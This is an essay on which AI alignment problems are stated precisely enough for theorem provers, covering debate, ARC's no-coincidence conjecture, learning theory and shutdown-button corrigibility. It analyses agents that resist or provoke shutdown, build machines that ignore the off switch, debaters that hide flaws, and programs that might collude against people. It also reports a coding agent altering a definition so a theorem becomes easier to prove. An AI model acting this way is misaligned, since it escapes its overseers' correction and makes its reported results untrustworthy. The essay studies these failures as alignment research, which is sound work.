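Getting better at proving theorems makes this agent choose worse. If its search ends before it finds the spurious proof, it takes the $10 by default. If it searches longer or more efficiently, it finds the proof and takes the $5 every time. It can't learn to avoid the error, because taking the $5 makes P true each time.

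You could redesign the agent to accept any proof that compares the two actions, starting with the shortest. This works in this simple universe because there is a very short proof that taking the $10 yields $10. If the universe behaved identically but were harder to predict, that proof would get longer, because it would have to work through the complications. The spurious proof can bypass them and stays about the same length, so at some point the agent finds it first. *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* makes the same point about our own universe, which is very complicated. A faster prover wouldn't help, because it would still find the spurious proof first, only sooner.

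Researchers have tried several repairs. One is the "chicken rule", which comes up in *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* and has the agent take the $10 if it ever proves that it will take the $5. This blocks one route to the mistake, but it only specifies what the agent does after that proof and leaves open what the $10 would have been worth.

Another idea is that no agent can be certain of its own actions, because hardware fails. *Embedded Agency* describes an agent that nearly always takes the left-hand path, and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. When it considers going right, it imagines being broken, expects disaster, and goes left. This reasoning is absurd even though all the agent's probabilities are well defined. You could instead make the agent occasionally try each action at random, so that it learns what really happens. That can work for choices that recur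 in similar form.

Scott Garrabrant, the lead author of *Logical Induction*, informally conjectured that proof length might separate real counterfactual consequences from spurious ones. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes a universe in which an agent receives 10 for a certain action if the axioms of arithmetic are consistent, 0 for the same action if they are inconsistent, and 5 for anything else. With a suitable agent, the conjecture classifies an intuitively spurious consequence as real. The post then has to argue that we should trust this intuition and that it is still meaningful in this example.

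Logical uncertainty was never in quite this state. People disagreed about how to assign the probabilities, but they had a long list of properties to aim for and a successful neighbouring theory to copy. The 2026 commenter who called many of the problems ill-defined used counterfactuals of this kind as the example, arguing that they are "nonexistent objects", so even listing the properties they should have takes philosophical progress. Logical induction didn't settle the question either. Garrabrant and colleagues included sensible answers to counterfactual questions among their seventeen properties, but described their algorithm's performance on that property as interesting but unclear.

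### When is a definition right?

The agent in the five-and-ten problem follows a precise rule and can still choose badly, so theorists need more than precision to tell a good definition from a bad one. In *Why Agent Foundations?*, John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, argues that a good definition must still capture the intended concept when a system optimizes hard for it. He calls such a definition a "true name".

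Wentworth starts from Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimize for it. He retells a story in which planners rewarded a Soviet factory for the number of nails it produced, and got huge numbers of tiny, useless ones. When they rewarded weight instead, they got heavy lumps of steel. A very capable AI system would optimize much harder than a nail factory, so a definition of "good outcome" or "obeys instructions" that is only roughly right could fail badly.

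Wentworth thinks some measures can hold up. Suppose engineers want to stop a secure device from leaking its internal signals by radio. They might require zero correlation between the radio signal and the internal signals, but a clever eavesdropper can still recover information from subtler statistical patterns. If they require zero mutual information instead, no eavesdropper can learn anything about the internal signals from the radio signal.

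For example, suppose an internal signal X is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the device leaks Y = X². The correlation between X and Y is zero because the cases X = 1 and X = −1 cancel out, yet anyone who sees Y knows whether X is zero. Y reveals about 0.92 of the 1.58 bits of Shannon entropy in X. Both requirements are precise and easy to write in Lean, but only mutual information measures what the engineers were worried about.

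One reader objected that nobody can confirm that mutual information is exactly zero, and that in practice it never will be. Wentworth replied, in the comments on *Why Agent Foundations?*, that Goodhart problems are about generalization, not approximation. If a measure always stays within a small amount ε of what you want, then the option that scores best on it is at most 2ε worse than the best option available, because the measure may overrate your choice by ε and underrate the best one by ε. Errors that are small everywhere therefore do little harm. The dangerous measures work in the cases you have looked at and are badly wrong in others. Proof-based counterfactuals fail this way, since they seem sensible while the proof search is short but break when it gets long.

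Wentworth's "acid test" for a definition is to show, mathematically and empirically, that whatever satisfies it also has the other properties people expect of the concept. Logical induction does well on the mathematical half, since ten expected properties follow from a criterion that doesn't mention them. Its algorithm is too slow to use, which makes the empirical half much harder to pass. The test also assumes that people know which properties to expect, and work on logical counterfactuals is stuck at that step.

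People can succeed without a true name. Wentworth acknowledges that competitive markets and reputations solved the problem of bad nails long before economists had a mathematical theory of either, and that one-time pads, a simple form of encryption, were obviously secure before anyone could prove it. But people also got markets and encryption wrong many times, often disastrously, and found out afterwards. He worries that with very capable AI, a failed attempt may look fine until it is too late to correct. Someone who expects plenty of chances to correct mistakes will see less need to settle the definitions first.

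### Hard problems, and proofs that improve definitions

The other half of the 2026 complaint, which the 2022 sceptic's claim leaves out, is that some problems are well defined but too hard. The commenter who made the complaint compared agent foundations with computability theory, the study of what programs can and can't do. Most questions in that field are intractable because programs are so complicated and varied that general results about them are hard to prove. Agent foundations has involved proofs about programs from the beginning, for example in work on "tiling" agents, which build successors they can trust to share their goals.

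Better provers should help with some of these problems, but no algorithm can work out what an arbitrary program will do, so no prover will answer every question of this type. Researchers in computability theory make progress by finding areas with enough structure to prove things. Alignment theorists would have to do the same while keeping what made the problem relevant to AI. Choosing a suitable class of programs requires finding definitions, and a problem that looks hard can turn out to be ill-defined.

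Work on proofs can also lead to better definitions. The philosopher Imre Lakatos argued this in *Proofs and Refutations* (1976), with the history of a formula about polyhedra as his main example. If you take the number of corners of a cube, subtract the edges and add the faces, you get 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. Leonhard Euler noticed in the 1750s that other polyhedra also give 2. Augustin-Louis Cauchy later offered a proof, which begins by removing one face and stretching the rest flat.

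Other mathematicians then found exceptions. A rectangular picture frame gives 16 − 32 + 16 = 0, and a cube with a smaller cube hollowed out of its middle gives 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. Some people said these were not real polyhedra. Lakatos thought it was more useful to ask which step of the proof fails for them. If you remove one face from either solid, you still can't stretch the rest out flat, so the theorem needs to be about solids for which you can. Nobody had a reason to single out that class of solids until the proof required it.

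Lakatos also describes Cauchy's 1821 claim that if infinitely many continuous functions add up to a definite sum, the sum is continuous too. Others found counterexamples within a few years, but it took until 1847 for Philipp Seidel to go back through the argument and identify the stronger kind of convergence it needed, which is now a standard definition. Anyone writing Cauchy's argument in Lean would get stuck at the faulty step immediately and would see more or less what condition was missing.

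Logical induction is a similar case. Its main theorem would fail without the seemingly technical rule that a trader's orders must vary continuously with prices. Consider a sentence that says "I am true if and only if my price is below 50 cents". Below 50 cents the sentence is true, so traders should buy it, and at 50 cents or above it is false, so they should sell. If a trader switches abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents, there is no price at which it does neither, and the construction of the market depends on finding such prices. If its orders change continuously, they must pass through zero at some price. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore built continuity into the definition of a trader, and the same condition lets them avoid the standard paradoxes of self-reference.

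The sceptic of 2022 was therefore too pessimistic about proof assistants. In the five-and-ten problem, for example, Löb's theorem exposed a flaw in a harmless-looking definition, and a prover could expose similar flaws in an afternoon. How useful this is depends on whether people can agree on what counts as a flaw. Cauchy's critics could check that a picture frame violates Euler's polyhedron formula by counting its corners, edges and faces. Everyone agrees that the agent in the five-and-ten problem should take the $10, but few cases about logical counterfactuals are that clear. Somebody still had to argue that the counterexample to Garrabrant's conjecture really was one.

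## Which alignment problems are stated well enough for a prover?

Theorists have already stated some other alignment questions, about debate, neural networks and learning agents, almost as exactly as Erdős stated his problems. A prover could start on these now. But they are questions about simplified models, so it also matters how much a proof would apply to a real AI system.

### Debate

Suppose an AI system claims that a large program has no bugs, and you can't check all of the code. In debate, a second system disputes the claim, and the two narrow their disagreement to something you can check, such as what one function returns on one input.

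In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proved that if both debaters play optimally, a judge who can do only a polynomial amount of work can decide any problem in PSPACE. This is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. A judge who reads a written proof, with nobody to criticize it, is limited to problems in NP, the class whose "yes" answers have short proofs that are easy to check. Computer scientists believe that NP is much smaller than PSPACE.

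You can rewrite any PSPACE problem as a question about a game: "is there a first move such that, for every reply, there is a second move such that ... the first player wins?" With two options at each of 100 moves, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible games, far too many to examine. But the judge only has to watch one, because the debater with the correct answer can win whatever the other debater does.

However, finding the winning move may take unlimited computing power, which real debaters don't have. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with a number x that is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows that x is not prime, but no known method finds the factors in a reasonable time. A dishonest debater claims that x is prime, divides the numbers up to x into ranges, and says that none of the ranges contains a factor.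 Both debaters know that this is false for at least one range, but neither knows which. If the honest debater challenges a range at random, it will probably choose one where the claim is true, and lose.

Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. It also came up in earlier experiments on debate, where nobody had designed it in.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues change the rules so that the honest debater no longer has to find the flaw. Alice, the "prover" in the protocol's name, makes a claim and breaks it into subclaims. Bob, the "estimator", says how likely each subclaim is to be true. Alice must then choose a subclaim whose probability she thinks Bob has set too high or too low, and say which. They repeat this with the chosen subclaim until they reach a question that a human judge can answer. Alice earns more the further off Bob was, but only if she got the direction right, and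 Bob loses whatever she earns.

Suppose one of Alice's ten subclaims is false and neither she nor Bob can tell which. Bob gives each a 10% chance of being false. Alice will most likely choose a true one, so Bob's estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If she hides a flaw the same way in the next round, his estimate is off by about 1 point. Alice gains very little by hiding the flaw because she can't find it either.

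The main theorem guarantees Alice at least a fixed average reward, even against a Bob with unlimited computing power, if she is honest and can break her claim into "stable" subclaims whose answers she knows. It also guarantees that if she is dishonest, some Bob who needs only moderately more computation than she does can limit her average reward roughly in proportion to how often her answers are right. A second theorem, derived from the first, is that at equilibrium Alice answers all but a small fraction of questions correctly.

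Stability means that small errors in the subclaims can't add up to a large error in the conclusion. If each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion must be wrong with probability at most ρ × ε, for some modest number ρ. Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the conclusion is that most studies do. If a random quarter of the favourable studies are flawed, the majority disappears. Each favourable study then has only a 25% chance of being flawed, but the conclusion is certain to fail, so ρ is 4. An argument with 100 steps that all have to be right is much more fragile. If exactly one step is wrong and it is equally likely to be any of them, each step has only a 1% chance of being wrong, but the argument is certain to fail, so ρ is 100.

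The protocol therefore favours conclusions with plenty of overlapping evidence. It rejects some true claims because every efficient argument for them is fragile, and it saves work over checking the whole argument only when ρ is much smaller than the number of subclaims. The bound on Bob's work also grows quickly with the number of subclaims Alice makes at once. It contains a factor of 2³𐞥 for q subclaims, which is 64 for two and about a billion for ten. A prover could look for a better protocol or a better bound, or try to show that none exists.

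The theorem is stated precisely enough that people could find an error in an earlier version. That version defined stability using conditional probabilities instead of the separate probability of each subclaim, and its main result did not hold. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, who are now co-authors, found and fixed the error. Lean's kernel would also have rejected the original proof.

But no proof can establish that the theorem's assumptions hold for real debates. The theorem assumes that the human judge answers the final, small questions correctly. AISI points out that results about equilibria apply only if training gets close enough to an equilibrium. It also notes that a system that is honest in nearly all cases can still make single errors, which could be disastrous when the stakes are high. Irving has since moved from AISI to Resolution, which is focusing on problems of this kind.

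### The no-coincidence conjecture

Nobody has proved that every digit appears equally often in π. But if 3 made up 11% of the digits instead of 10%, mathematicians would expect there to be a reason. The mathematician Timothy Gowers generalized this intuition into the principle that outrageous coincidences in mathematics always have an explanation.

ARC's research depends on something similar being true of neural networks. A trained network does far better on its training data than a network with random parameters, and ARC wants to explain why in terms of the network's internal structure. Its executive director writes in *Returning to ARC* that the plan is to use such explanations to detect and address misalignment. For instance, a computer could use them to detect unusual behaviour or estimate the chance of a rare disaster.

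Only some researchers share the Alignment Research Center (ARC)'s intuition that these explanations exist, and the claim is hard to argue about because it is vague. ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* therefore replaces it with an exact conjecture about circuits, which pass a string of bits through layers of simple gates. A circuit is reversible if you can undo every gate, so different inputs always give different outputs.

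Let C be a reversible circuit that turns 3n bits into 3n bits. Say that C has property P if it never turns an input ending in n zeros into an output ending in n zeros. The conjecture is that there is a polynomial-time algorithm V, which reads C and an extra string π, with two properties:

- If C has property P, then some π makes V accept, and the length of π is polynomial in the size of C.
- For 99% of random reversible circuits, no π makes V accept.

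A random circuit has n² layers of n gates each. Each gate is equally likely to be any of the 40,320 reversible functions from three bits to three bits. Which bits go to which gate is also random.

Such a circuit should scramble its input so thoroughly that it is very unlikely to have property P. There are 2²ⁿ inputs that end in n zeros, and each has a chance of about 2⁻ⁿ of producing an output that also ends in n zeros. The chance that none does is roughly e to the power −2ⁿ. For n = 10, about a million inputs each have a chance of 1 in 1,024, so the expected number of such outputs is about a thousand. The chance of getting none is around 1 in 10⁴⁴⁵.

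Some circuits do have the property, but for a reason. For example, if a circuit flips every bit, an input that ends in zeros gives an output that ends in ones. The string π is supposed to describe a reason of this kind, and V checks it. V may accept circuits that lack the property, as long as it rejects nearly all random ones.

ARC reached this definition after finding flaws in two simpler ones. The first used circuits with a single output bit and treated "always outputs 1" as the coincidence, but V could do well by trying a few random inputs, without using an explanation. The second used circuits with 2n input bits and n output bits that never output all zeros, a property that random sampling can't detect. But random circuits that aren't reversible often give the same output whatever the input, so the coincidence might not be surprising. The reversible version avoids both problems, as far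 as ARC knows, and ARC says it would revise the conjecture if someone found another trick. A prover could help a lot with finding such tricks, because a clever V that makes the conjecture trivial is easy to recognize.

If the conjecture is true and someone finds a natural V, then V would work like a proof checker for heuristic arguments. That would be a big step for ARC, but it wouldn't fully solve its problem. The conjecture implies that a suitable π exists, not that anyone can find it, and a trained network is not a circuit with property P. V might also exist for an uninteresting reason unrelated to explanations. If the conjecture is false, ARC says it may lose confidence that neural networks are explainable in its sense, and change direction.

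The conjecture looks extremely hard to prove or refute. It is a weaker version of the claim that NP = coNP, which says that whenever "yes" answers to a type of question have short proofs, "no" answers do too. Most computer scientists think NP = coNP is false. For instance, you can show that a puzzle has a solution by writing it down, but there may be no short way to show that it has none. If NP did equal coNP, every circuit with property P would have a short proof of it, and V could check that proof. So a refutation of the conjecture would also prove that NP ≠ coNP, and hence that P ≠ NP, which is another Millennium problem. The only exception would be a refutation showing that more than 1% of random circuits have property P. In that case the property would not be an outrageous coincidence, and Jacob Hilton, ARC's vice president of research, has written that ARC would probably have to abandon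 the conjecture.

A proof might not exist either. The Alignment Research Center suspects that if the conjecture is true, it is independent of the standard axioms of mathematics, because those axioms can't rule out that some circuit has property P by luck. It still thinks someone could find a V that probably works. Provers could then try to refute candidates for V, or prove results that rest on other unproved assumptions. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, for example, shows that a weak form of the conjecture implies much stronger forms under one plausible extra assumption.

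The conjecture appears to still be open, and none of the AI results described earlier concerns it. It may be the best example of a well-stated problem that better provers might never solve.

### Two questions from learning theory

Learning theorists usually try to prove that an agent's regret is sub-linear, meaning it grows more slowly than the time the agent has been running. If regret grows like the square root of time, an agent that has taken a million steps has lost the equivalent of about 1,000 of them, or 0.1%. The agent can learn by trial and error, because its early mistakes stop mattering.

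The usual guarantees of sub-linear regret fail if some mistakes are permanent. One question on AISI's list, from Kosoy's agenda, is whether an algorithm can keep its regret sub-linear when the environment contains irreversible "trap" states and the true environment may not be among the hypotheses the agent considers. AISI suggests password-guessing games as the standard test.

An example shows why the question needs another assumption. Suppose a machine pays $1 a day once you enter the right ten-digit code, but shuts down forever if you enter a wrong one. An agent that knows nothing about the code will almost certainly earn nothing, whether it guesses or not, so its regret relative to an agent that knows the code grows by $1 every day. No algorithm can do better across all ten billion codes. A useful theorem therefore has to restrict the environments, perhaps by giving the agent advice, or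 use a less demanding comparison. A prover could quickly determine whether a particular version is true. It is harder to choose a version that is neither hopeless nor trivial, and that is informative about real AI agents.

AISI's list also includes a question about hidden rewards. In most reinforcement learning theory, the agent receives its reward at each step. But people care about things like suffering and biodiversity, which an AI system can't observe directly. So suppose that the world has a hidden state, and that a function R* measures how good each state is. The agent sees only observations, chooses actions, and occasionally receives a label, such as a person's judgement that one outcome was better than another.

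AISI asks under what conditions these data determine R*, and how much data the agent would need. If the data don't determine R*, AISI asks whether the agent can at least find lower and upper bounds on R* tight enough to rule out catastrophic actions.

If a healthy forest and a perfect film of a forest always lead to the same observations and labels, an agent can't learn from any amount of data whether the true function assigns value to both or only to the forest. But an agent that assumed the worst about the film would still have a reason not to replace the forest with one. A prover could work on these problems once someone specifies the observations and labels, but it couldn't determine whether human values really are a function of the state of the world.

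Other questions on the list are far from this stage. One is what the right formal language is for reasoning about agents with limited computing power, and the answer would be a set of definitions.

### Problems written by AI

In July 2026, Claude Fable 5 wrote about 200 pages of open problems in one night while Lionel Levine, a mathematician at Cornell University, slept. Levine then asked OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol to check whether the problems were really open, well posed and plausibly relevant to AI safety, as he describes in *Math for AI Safety* (2026). The problems that passed started a public collection, also called Math for AI Safety. The paper introduces eight problems from the collection, sorted by field so that mathematicians can easily find problems in their own.

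This suggests that AI can produce formal statements as well as proofs. But one AI model wrote the problems and another judged them. Levine does not say how many problems failed the audit, or whether people independently assessed those that passed.

The best sign of quality is something Sol found along the way about Löb's theorem, which led the agent in the five-and-ten problem to take the wrong bill. The same theorem can also lead two programs to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In that game, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. The programs can cooperate if they can read each other's code and each is written to cooperate when it can prove that the other will.

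Both programs cooperate, even though each seems to be waiting for the other. If the claim "both programs cooperate" is provable, each program will find a proof and cooperate, so the claim is true. This implication can be proved from the programs' code, so by Löb's theorem the claim itself is provable, and both programs find a proof and cooperate. Neither can be exploited, because each cooperates only if it has a proof that the other will.

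Real programs can't search forever, so in 2019 Andrew Critch published a version of Löb's theorem for programs that search only for proofs up to a certain length. Seven years later, Sol found a gap in the published proof and suggested a repair. Critch corrected the theorem's assumptions, and other researchers have since proved a version of it in Lean.

The remaining question is the first of Levine's eight. If a proof system can prove "if P is provable, then P" in k symbols, how many symbols does the shortest proof of P need? With a good upper bound, we would know how much computation two programs need to cooperate. The problem is close to ideal for a prover because the definitions are settled and a bound for even one system would be progress. Its importance for safety is less clear. Future AI agents may not be able to read and reason about each other's code, and Levine notes that if they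 can, they could also collude against people.

Two of the other problems are exact questions about tiny neural networks:

- **The coin.** In a well-known experiment, an AI agent learned to collect a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of a video game level. When researchers moved the coin, the agent still went right. Levine asks about a one-dimensional version in which a small network learns by imitating a perfect player, and the coin is in a random place in a fraction ε of training episodes. What is the probability that the network ignores the coin and goes right? If the network is linear, the answer depends on how the inputs are encoded and not on the random starting parameters. For other networks of finite width the question is open, even for a width of two and even when ε is zero.
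- **Simple and readable solutions.** People have taken apart networks that learned to add numbers on a clock face, and found that the networks used waves of particular frequencies. Levine asks whether every solution that singular learning theory counts as simplest must have this readable form. The first interesting case has a clock with five numbers and a network with nine hidden neurons, and he suggests that computer algebra might be enough to find a counterexample.

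Even this collection contains problems that still need a definition. One concerns how the local learning coefficient changes as a network passes through stages of training. Between stages, the network sits at a saddle point, where the loss falls in some directions and rises in others, and the usual definition of the coefficient doesn't apply there. Levine suggests a replacement but writes that the definition is "part of the problem".

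Even a problem stated exactly on paper still has to be written in Lean. Mario Brčić maintains the AI Safety Formalization Atlas, which collects Lean proofs of results relevant to AI safety, along with verdicts on proposed solutions to problems from Levine's collection. The Manifund funding proposal *Formalizing mathematical AI safety research in Lean* suggests writing conjectures in Lean now so that AI systems can solve them later with a lot of computing power. Its author had already seen the coding agent Claude Code occasionally change a definition to make a theorem easier to prove, so having the same AI system write a statement and prove it may be risky.

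### Proofs about a model of the world

The most ambitious plan is to prove that a particular AI system will behave safely. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA, 2024) argued for this in the thesis of its Safeguarded AI programme. Passing a test provides little reassurance, because users may build the model into larger software or phrase requests in ways that the testers didn't try.

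David Dalrymple, in *Mathematics for Safe AI*, gives an example from the board game Go. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned to beat programs considered even stronger than AlphaGo. The programs failed to detect when Pelrine was about to capture a ring of their stones, a weakness that years of excellent results had not revealed.

Dalrymple, who directs ARIA's programme, wants people and AI systems to build mathematical models of the relevant parts of the world, in a form people can inspect, and to write a specification of what must and must not happen. An AI system would then propose a solution and a proof that, according to the model, the solution meets the specification. Someone could check the proof without trusting the system that wrote it.

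In Go the world model is easy to write, because the rules of the game describe everything that can happen. No such complete set of rules exists for a hospital or a city. Levine describes a delivery drone whose map wrongly marks a highway as the destination. Even with a proof that it always lands where the map marks the destination, the drone would land on the highway. The specification can be wrong too, for example if it covers where the drone should land but not what it may fly over.

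Dalrymple believes that people will eventually be able to model the physical world and the social conditions on which human flourishing depends. He concedes that it may be impossible to verify a fully general AI system, and suggests using AI to develop specifications and provable solutions for particular tasks instead. This seems most promising for engineered systems whose physics people already understand well. Better provers would remove a bottleneck there, because the proofs would be long and tedious. But a prover can only start after someone has written the model and the specification, and nobody has written them for most of the tasks that people worry about.

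The table compares the main examples.

| Problem | Does an exact statement exist? | What would a proof establish? | What remains informal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prover-estimator debate | Yes, and people have proved the main theorem | At equilibrium, a debater can't profit by hiding a flaw that neither side can find | Whether judges answer the small questions correctly, real arguments are stable and training comes close to equilibrium |
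| No-coincidence conjecture | Yes | Circuits with a very surprising property have short explanations that a computer can check | Whether this carries over to trained networks, and whether anyone can find the explanations |
| Regret with traps | Partly: someone has to choose the environments and the standard of comparison | An agent can learn well even though some mistakes are permanent | Whether real environments satisfy the assumptions |
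| Hidden rewards | Mostly: someone has to specify the observations and labels | Which data are enough to learn what people value, or to rule out catastrophes | Whether a function of the world's state can represent human values |
| Bounded version of Löb's theorem | Yes, once you choose a proof system | How much computation two programs need to cooperate by proof | Whether AI agents will be able to read each other's code, and whether people would benefit |
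| The coin | Yes | How likely a small network is to learn the wrong goal | Whether large networks behave in the same way |
| Safety relative to a world model | Only after someone writes a model and a specification for the task | The system meets the specification in every case that the model allows | Whether the model matches the world and the specification covers the harms that matter |

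## Can AI find the right definitions?

Somebody had to find the right definitions before anyone could prove Shannon's theorems or those about logical induction. AI systems could help find such definitions, but this takes a different skill from the ones they have shown most clearly so far.

### Translation, conjecture and definition

When an AI system translates a settled idea into formal language, an expert can check the translation against the original. For example, number theorists agreed on what the Riemann hypothesis meant long before anyone wrote it in Lean, so they can tell whether a Lean version states it correctly.

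Proposing a conjecture takes more imagination, but it still concerns objects that people have defined. Anthropic's *LLMs Conjecture, Prove, and Challenge* (2026) describes a case from particle physics. Physicists had calculated by hand how small numbers of gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, scatter off each other in a special situation. The formulas became enormous as the number of gluons grew. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro simplified them, spotted a pattern and conjectured a short formula for any number of gluons. Another version of the model proved it after about 12 hours. But the physicists had chosen the situation, following a clue in earlier work, and they already knew how to check the formula against individual cases.

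Someone who wants to define "accepts correction" has no existing definition to match and no agreed cases to test a new one against. Lean's kernel can check proofs, but it can't tell whether a definition captures the intended concept. No program can compare a definition with the worry that prompted it either, so it is hard to train AI to find good definitions because there is no checkable reward.

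### Signals that could stand in for a reward

Developers could instead reward properties that good definitions usually have, such as meeting a list of requirements. Given Shannon's three conditions, a prover could confirm that entropy meets them and that no other formula does. But Shannon had to write those conditions, and if people leave out a requirement, training will favour definitions that meet the listed ones but violate the missing one.

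A program could also search for a trivial object that satisfies the definition. ARC dropped its first version of the no-coincidence conjecture because a checker could do well by trying a few random inputs. However, a search that finds nothing may have been too weak, and even a nontrivial definition can be irrelevant.

People trusted logical induction because its criterion implied ten properties they already wanted. An AI system could match this by writing those ten properties into its definition. Judging definitions this way also favours what people already believe, and a new concept may have few known results to check a definition against.

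A definition that shortened many existing proofs in Mathlib would probably capture a useful concept. But the shortest proof can be about the wrong thing. In the five-and-ten problem, the agent makes the wrong choice because the spurious proof is shorter than the sensible one.

Success at predicting experimental results is the only one of these signals that comes from outside mathematics. For example, developers could score a definition of "agent" on how well it predicts what trained models do. But that evidence can only come from existing models, and the definition might fail for more capable ones.

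Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, suggested a slower test in an interview with Epoch AI. You could wait five years and count how many new results use an idea. This is close to how mathematicians judge each other's work, but five years is far too long to wait for a training signal.

Combining the signals would help, but under Goodhart's law, a model trained to maximize them can learn to produce definitions that score well without being right. It seems safer to use the signals to reject candidate definitions than to train on them. A prover can do much of the rejecting, as the history of one definition shows.

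### Defining an agent that accepts shutdown

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call an AI system corrigible if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it. To make the problem small enough to study, they considered a single kind of correction, a shutdown button. They looked for a utility function that would make an agent behave as follows:

1. It shuts down if someone presses the button.
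2. It has no incentive to prevent a press.
3. It has no incentive to cause a press.
4. It builds other agents, or successors to itself, only if they obey the button too.
5. Otherwise, it does its normal job.

The list is this long because the first requirement alone is too weak. An agent that locks the button in a safe meets it trivially, since nobody ever presses the button. A prover could find this agent almost immediately, but a person has to say that locking the button away isn't what anyone meant by accepting shutdown. That judgement leads to the second requirement.

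An obvious fix is to reward the agent for its normal work if nobody presses the button, and give it a fixed reward for shutting down if someone does. Suppose normal work is worth 100 and the chance of a press is 50%.

If the reward for shutting down is 0, an agent that leaves the button alone expects 50. If it can give up 10 units of work to make sure nobody presses the button, it will, because it then gets 90. If the reward is 200, the agent expects 150 from leaving the button alone and 200 from provoking a press. Soares and colleagues prove in general that the agent will give up some work to prevent a press when the reward is low enough, and to cause one when the reward is high enough. An agent that can't reach its own button might deliberately do harm so that the programmers press it.

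A reward of exactly 100 removes both incentives, but only while the agent's prospects stay the same. If the agent wins a lottery, it has a reason to guard the button again.

A prover could have supplied these proofs, which take a few lines of algebra, and solved for the reward that balances the two cases. It couldn't have determined which actions count as manipulation. The researchers described manipulation simply, as the agent giving something up to make a button press less likely, and they pointed out that this description is imperfect. For example, an agent might take extra trouble to ensure that a new subagent obeys the button. This could reassure the programmers and make a press less likely, but it wouldn't count as manipulation in the ordinary sense.

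People disagree about whether wanting to be shut down is a flaw. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) recommends building agents with that goal, because one that escapes human control and reaches its shutdown button "will simply push it and be done". The paper also discusses the worry that such an agent would manipulate people into pressing the button, and argues that it isn't so serious.

**Utility indifference.** Soares and colleagues then adapted a more general repair from Stuart Armstrong, one of the co-authors. It adjusts the reward for each action the agent might take, so that the agent always expects the same total whether or not someone presses the button. If N scores the agent's normal work and S scores how well it shuts down, the utility function U is:

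```text
if nobody presses:   U = N
if someone presses:  U = S + (expected N without a press)
                           − (expected S with a press)
```

Both expectations depend on what the agent does before anyone has a chance to press the button. After a press, the two added terms are fixed, so the agent can do better only by raising S, and it shuts down properly. Before a press, it expects the same utility whether or not the button is pressed, so it won't give up any normal work to change the odds of a press.

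Small changes to this formula matter. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) examines a naive version that calculates the compensation only once the agent reaches the point where it can be shut down. This agent can still have an incentive to avoid that point.

The formula fails the fourth requirement. Suppose the agent is writing software to control heavy machinery on a building site. If the machines obey the button, the agent gets slightly less done, so N is 99 instead of 100. If they ignore it, a shutdown would go very badly, so S would be −1,000 instead of 0.

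With obedient machines, the agent expects 99 whether or not someone presses the button. With disobedient ones, it expects 100 if nobody presses it and −1,000 + 100 + 1,000, which is also 100, if someone does. Because the formula adds back the 1,000 lost in the disaster, the agent builds the disobedient machines. Soares and colleagues prove that it makes this choice however small the gain and however large the damage.

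This is a serious defect, because Arbital's *Utility indifference* puts preserving the switch first among the aims of such a design. Armstrong's own version avoids this failure, but the agent then acts as if it had false beliefs and takes bad gambles.

To see the other failure, suppose that the agent's work is worth 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. The agent can just watch, or it can first build a small arm that will press the button if the coin lands tails.

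If the agent only watches, it expects 5. If it builds the arm, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the expected value of N given no press is 10. The formula gives the agent the same amount after a press, so the agent builds the arm. It acts as if pressing the button after bad news could prevent the bad news. In a more realistic setting, an agent might commit to doing damage whenever things go badly, so that people press the button.

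The theorem that the agent won't accept a loss to influence the button is still true. It even implies that the agent builds the arm, because the theorem defines a loss as a drop in the expected value of N without a press, and the arm raises that value. If you had asked a prover whether this agent ever manipulates the button in the sense Soares and colleagues defined, it would correctly have answered no.

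A program could still have helped find the problem. It could go through small worlds with a few actions and outcomes, calculate what the agent does in each, and list the cases where its choice changes the chance of a press. A person would then have to separate the harmful cases from harmless ones like the reassuring subagent, but this is much easier than thinking of the coin and the arm unaided.

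Soares and colleagues suggest that the agent could avoid the mistake with the coin by reasoning about what would have happened if no one had pressed the button. But that requires a satisfactory account of counterfactuals. The fourth requirement also seems to conflict with the fifth, because an agent that does exactly its normal job until someone presses the button can't devote any resources to staying easy to shut down.

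Somebody therefore has to decide how many resources the agent should use to make sure it can still be shut down. Without a limit, it might use up valuable resources checking this again and again. It is also unclear what "shut down" means halfway through a construction project. Machinery that stops suddenly could endanger people nearby, but an agent that first dismantles what it has built would have to keep running for hours or days. A prover can work out the consequences of each option, but the choice depends on what people want the shutdown button to do.

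### Starting from axioms

Researchers can also write their requirements as axioms and find out what follows, without first proposing an agent. A representation theorem shows that everything satisfying the axioms has a particular form. Shannon's uniqueness theorem is one example. Another is John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's proof that if preferences over gambles satisfy a few conditions, they amount to maximizing the expected value of some utility function. An impossibility theorem instead shows that nothing satisfies all the axioms.

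Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, sets out a theorem of this kind by Elliott Thornley. It concerns an agent that can leave its shutdown button alone, make a press less likely or make one more likely. Thornley makes six assumptions:

- The agent's preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available.
- If it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then it likes A at least as much as C.
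- It prefers a higher chance of the option it likes better.
- It doesn't mind if probability shifts between options that it likes equally.
- It plans by predicting what it will choose later and working backwards.
- It doesn't care in itself whether it has tampered with the button, only about what results.

It follows that the agent will reliably try to prevent a press if it prefers what it expects without one, and to cause a press if it prefers what it expects after one. To get an agent that does neither, you have to give up one of the six assumptions or make sure the agent has neither preference.

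The theorem doesn't determine which to choose. Thorstad gives the example of a dog that picks up something foul on a walk. All else being equal, the dog would rather eat it, but it drops it when asked. Some ways of building an agent like this give up the last assumption, while others keep all six.

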